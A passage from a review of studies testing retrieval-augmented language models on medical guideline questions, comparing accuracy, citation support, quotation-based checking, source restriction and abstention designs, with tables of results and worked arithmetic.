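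Radke and colleagues tested their system on 306 multiple-choice practice questions for a European cardiology exam. It got 73.5% right, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4 and 44.0% for GPT-3.5. Retrieval may not explain the whole gain, because the system also had a prompt written for multiple-choice questions. On the other hand, some answers that agreed with the newest guidelines were marked wrong because the exam material was out of date. The test didn't score citations, so it didn't measure how often the system cited the wrong passage.

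### The neurology test

Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025) checked the sources in *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*. They wrote 130 questions based on 13 guidelines from the American Academy of Neurology, a professional body. Half were direct questions and half described a patient. They asked each system every question four times, and neurologists rated the 520 answers without knowing which system had written them.

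| System | Correct | Inaccurate | Wrong | Answers with a faulty source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from memory | 60% | 28% | 12% | 42% |
| GPT-4o with the guidelines | 87% | 10% | 4% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 with web search | 67% | 22% | 11% | 0.2% |

Supplying the guidelines cut the number of "wrong" answers from 60 to 19. Masanneck and colleagues classed an answer as wrong if it was incorrect, very incomplete or potentially dangerous, or if it didn't answer the question. They didn't count harmful answers separately, but they warn that some answers were potentially harmful even with retrieval.

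An answer counted as faulty in the last column if even one of its references had a wrong detail, so the column isn't a fabrication rate. Only one person checked the references. Even so, the fall from 42% to 14% is large. The web-search system had a faulty source in only one of its 520 answers, yet it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as GPT-4o with the guidelines. Masanneck and colleagues didn't test that Llama model without search, so the results don't show how much search helped it.

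GPT-4o with the guidelines got 92% of direct questions right but only 82% of questions about patients. Masanneck and colleagues suggest that descriptions of patients share fewer words with the guidelines, which makes the search less precise. Some answers gave sound advice but misrepresented the guidelines. One gave the correct dose of folic acid but wrongly claimed that the epilepsy guidelines don't cover the subject.

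The test favoured retrieval because the collection contained exactly the guidelines the questions were based on. The models date from 2024, so the gain from supplying documents is now more informative than the absolute scores.

### When the search finds the wrong passages

Retrieval did much worse with a large, mixed collection of medical texts. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) asked two models 200 medical questions, with and without 16 retrieved passages. Eighteen medical experts judged the passages and the answers. They found only 21.8% of the passages relevant, and for 31% of the questions they found no relevant passages.

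With these passages, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were factually correct fell from 68% to 62%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, it fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The differences are small, and the experts agreed only moderately on factual accuracy, but retrieval didn't help. Poor passages also seemed to keep the models from using what they already knew. When the passages lacked an essential fact, Llama included that fact 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% when it answered the same questions without retrieval.

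The models also added references that weren't among the passages. These made up 11.1% of GPT-4o's references and 34.5% of Llama's. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, 13.3% and 77.2% of these additions, respectively, could not be confirmed to exist. If the sample was typical, the share of all references that were unverifiable was:

GPT-4o: 0.111 × 0.133 = 1.5%

Llama: 0.345 × 0.772 = 26.6%

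A simple program could have caught these additions by rejecting any reference that didn't match a retrieved document.

Kim and colleagues then rewrote the search queries and trained a filter to remove irrelevant passages. On medical question sets, all nine models tested had higher average accuracy with the improved system than with ordinary retrieval. But the two strongest models did no better with it than when answering from memory. Retrieval may still be worthwhile for such models, since it can supply newer documents and gives the reader a passage to check.

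### How often cited pages support the claims

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes SourceCheckup, which measures how often the web pages a model cites support its medical statements. GPT-4 wrote questions based on pages from the Mayo Clinic, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and a Reddit forum. Five models answered with links to sources. GPT-4 then split each answer into statements and compared every statement with every page the answer cited. A statement passed if any of those pages supported it, even if the answer had cited that page for something else. GPT-4's verdicts matched the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time.

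Models without web access gave working links only 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 with search didn't have this problem, but the pages it cited didn't support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The final version of the study, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covers seven models and 800 questions and reports almost the same figures for GPT-4o with search.

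Unsupported statements probably cluster in certain answers. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, only 24% of four-statement answers would be fully supported. Just over half of the answers actually were, and answers in one sample averaged between four and five statements. Someone who finds one unsupported statement therefore has good reason to check the rest of the answer.

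Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), the researchers' account of the first version, describes GPT-4 with search recommending a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current one way. The page it cited covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send current both ways and use less energy.

Fan and colleagues found a similar rate of unsupported claims for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5 with search. No comparable published test appears to exist for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 with web search.

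### Real quotations that prove too little

The best recent evidence on guidelines comes from *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which gave 14 models sections of four guidelines from the American Heart Association and the American Diabetes Association instead of letting them search the web. The models had to answer 222 questions and support every claim with a word-for-word quotation. A program checked that the quotation appeared in the guideline, and another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged whether it supported the claim.

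| Model | Claims with a real quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Claims supported after adding other text the model had read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

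Claude Opus 5 scored 37.1%, but in most of its failures the quotation was too short rather than the claim invented. For example, it wrote that a pregnant patient should take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks, but its quotation didn't mention when to start. When DeepSeek searched the sections Opus 5 had read, it found the missing evidence for most of these claims. Opus 5 also wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, but that explained only part of the gap between them.

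A more serious failure was overstated force, where a claim makes a recommendation sound stronger than the guideline does. By DeepSeek's count, this occurred in 40 of the 645 claims (6%) for which Opus 5 gave a real quotation, even though Opus 5 had the guideline's exact wording.

DeepSeek agreed with each of two human reviewers on about 90% of a sample. A third model, Grok 4.3, was stricter with every model tested, so the exact percentages depend on which model is the judge.

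### What happens to 100 questions

Suppose a hospital's system finds the right document for 90 of 100 questions, and its answers are faithful to the document in 95% of those cases. The number of supported answers is:

100 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5

The other 14.5 answers are safe only if the system abstains or a person checks them. The search failed in ten of them, and in the remaining 4.5 the model had the right document but misreported it. Abstention can deal with failed searches, because the system may detect that none of its extracts answers the question. It does little for misreported documents, where somebody has to compare the answer with the passage.

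If the system abstains on eight of the ten failed searches, it answers 92 questions, and 6.5 of those answers (7.1%) are unsupported. If it never abstains, 14.5% of its answers are unsupported.

Search quality makes a large difference. Zhang and colleagues measured how often several methods found the guideline section a question came from. The last column is based on the assumption that 95% of the resulting answers are faithful.

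| Search method | Right section found | Supported answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords, top five sections | 72.5% | 68.9 |
| Similarity of meaning, top five sections | 79.7% | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash choosing from section summaries | 91.9% | 87.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 choosing from section summaries | 93.2% | 88.5 |

These rates may be a little low, because another section sometimes contained the same advice. But every question had an answer in the collection, which won't be true on a hospital ward.

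Faithfulness of 95% may be optimistic for weaker models. In *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026), Llama 70B wrote questions and answers from textbook passages and hallucinated in 19.7% of the answers. At that rate, the hospital would get only 72.3 supported answers. But the study's definition of hallucination was broad and included failures to follow instructions.

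The 95% also has to apply to the whole answer, not just to each claim. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being faithful, an answer with six claims has a 74% chance of being entirely faithful, and one with 20 claims has only a 36% chance. Newer models may make more claims per answer. In tests without retrieval, *Med-V1* found that GPT-4o averaged 5 to 7 claims per answer and GPT-5 averaged 19 to 36, depending on the citation style. Asking for short answers is an easy way to reduce the number of errors per answer.

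### Showing the guideline's own words

The most restrictive design lets the model select text but not write the answer. In *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026), a model chooses a guideline and then lists the numbers of the relevant lines. An ordinary program prints those lines, so the wording always comes from the guideline. The researchers tested this on guidelines from two English hospital organisations and from NICE.

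Three clinicians on the research team reviewed answers to 96 questions about one hospital's emergency guidelines. They rated 95.8% relevant and found no major omissions. Four answers were irrelevant, because a model can still choose the wrong lines. When the model had to choose the smallest safe set of sentences, 16.7% of the answers had a major omission.

The main drawback is length. On full NICE guidelines, GPT-5-mini's line selections averaged 441 words, while the reference answers averaged 28. A doctor in a hurry may not read that much. The study also left out tables and flowcharts, which is a serious gap for information about doses. One answer about kidney stones omitted the size and position of the stone because that information was in a table.

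A less restrictive design lets the model write the answer but requires an exact quotation for each claim. Checking that a quotation appears in the source is fast and needs no second model. But Zhang and colleagues accepted quotations with a gap in the middle, so "enoxaparin is ... recommended" could pass even if the guideline read "enoxaparin is not recommended". Few of the quotations in their test had such gaps.

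Deleting every claim without a real quotation would remove only 2% of Claude Opus 5's claims but 43.5% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Deleting every claim that its quotation didn't fully support would remove 62.9% of Opus 5's claims. Most of those had support elsewhere in the text the model had read, so it would be better to ask for a fuller quotation before deleting them. When Zhang and colleagues told models to quote support for every point, Opus 5's share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 54.0%. Across all the models, quotations became about 27% longer.

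A second model can also check each claim, though this takes extra time and computing and raises some false alarms. Even a fully supported claim may not suit the patient. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats suitability as a separate question from whether the source exists and supports the claim. For example, a model could correctly quote NHS England's dose for early pregnancy to a woman to whom RCOG's dose applies.

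### Limiting which issuers the system can cite

Masanneck and colleagues suggest restricting web search to authoritative sites, such as the American Academy of Neurology's. A program can enforce this by rejecting any link that isn't on an approved list. The restriction would keep out hoaxes like bixonimania and most outdated copies on other websites, but it wouldn't stop the model from misreading an approved document. Commercial legal tools drew on their vendors' own databases and still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of test questions.

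A narrow list also reduces coverage. A system that could cite only RCOG would miss the international guideline that replaced the College's advice on polycystic ovary syndrome. Whoever maintains the list therefore needs to know when responsibility for a subject moves to another body.

Keeping a private collection of documents takes more work. The European Society of Cardiology publishes up to five guidelines at each annual congress, and staff have to add the new ones, remove outdated versions and correct conversion errors. Copyright can also be an obstacle, and it prevented Radke and colleagues from releasing their system publicly.

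### Abstaining when the documents have no answer

Zhang and colleagues told models to say that they couldn't find guidance when the supplied sections didn't contain it. Their test doesn't show how well this worked, because the guidelines contained an answer to every question. Ive and colleagues instead told their model to choose the closest guideline if none matched, so a question the collection doesn't cover can produce real but irrelevant advice.

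Requiring a system to abstain whenever it finds no relevant passage can make it much less useful if the search is poor. In Kim and colleagues' test, such a system would have declined 31% of the questions, including some that GPT-4o could have answered correctly from memory. A hospital might accept that rate for questions about doses but not for general explanations. Better search lets the system answer more questions without lowering the standard of evidence.

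The simplest way to request abstention is through a prompt. Prompts can change a model's behaviour substantially, and one improved how GPT-5.2 worded weak bowel recommendations. But a prompt has to counteract any habit of guessing that the model learned in training. Developers could instead reward abstention and penalise unsupported answers during training, using examples where the supplied documents contain no answer. They would also need examples where the answer is present but hard to find, or the model could learn to decline too often.

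Most hospitals and law firms can't do this training themselves. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* notes that further training is expensive, and impossible for outsiders when a company keeps its model closed. But they can still test abstention before they buy or install a system. They can remove one guideline from the collection, ask 50 questions that only that guideline answers, and count how often the system reports that it has no source. They can then put the guideline back and repeat the questions to check that the system doesn't refuse everything.
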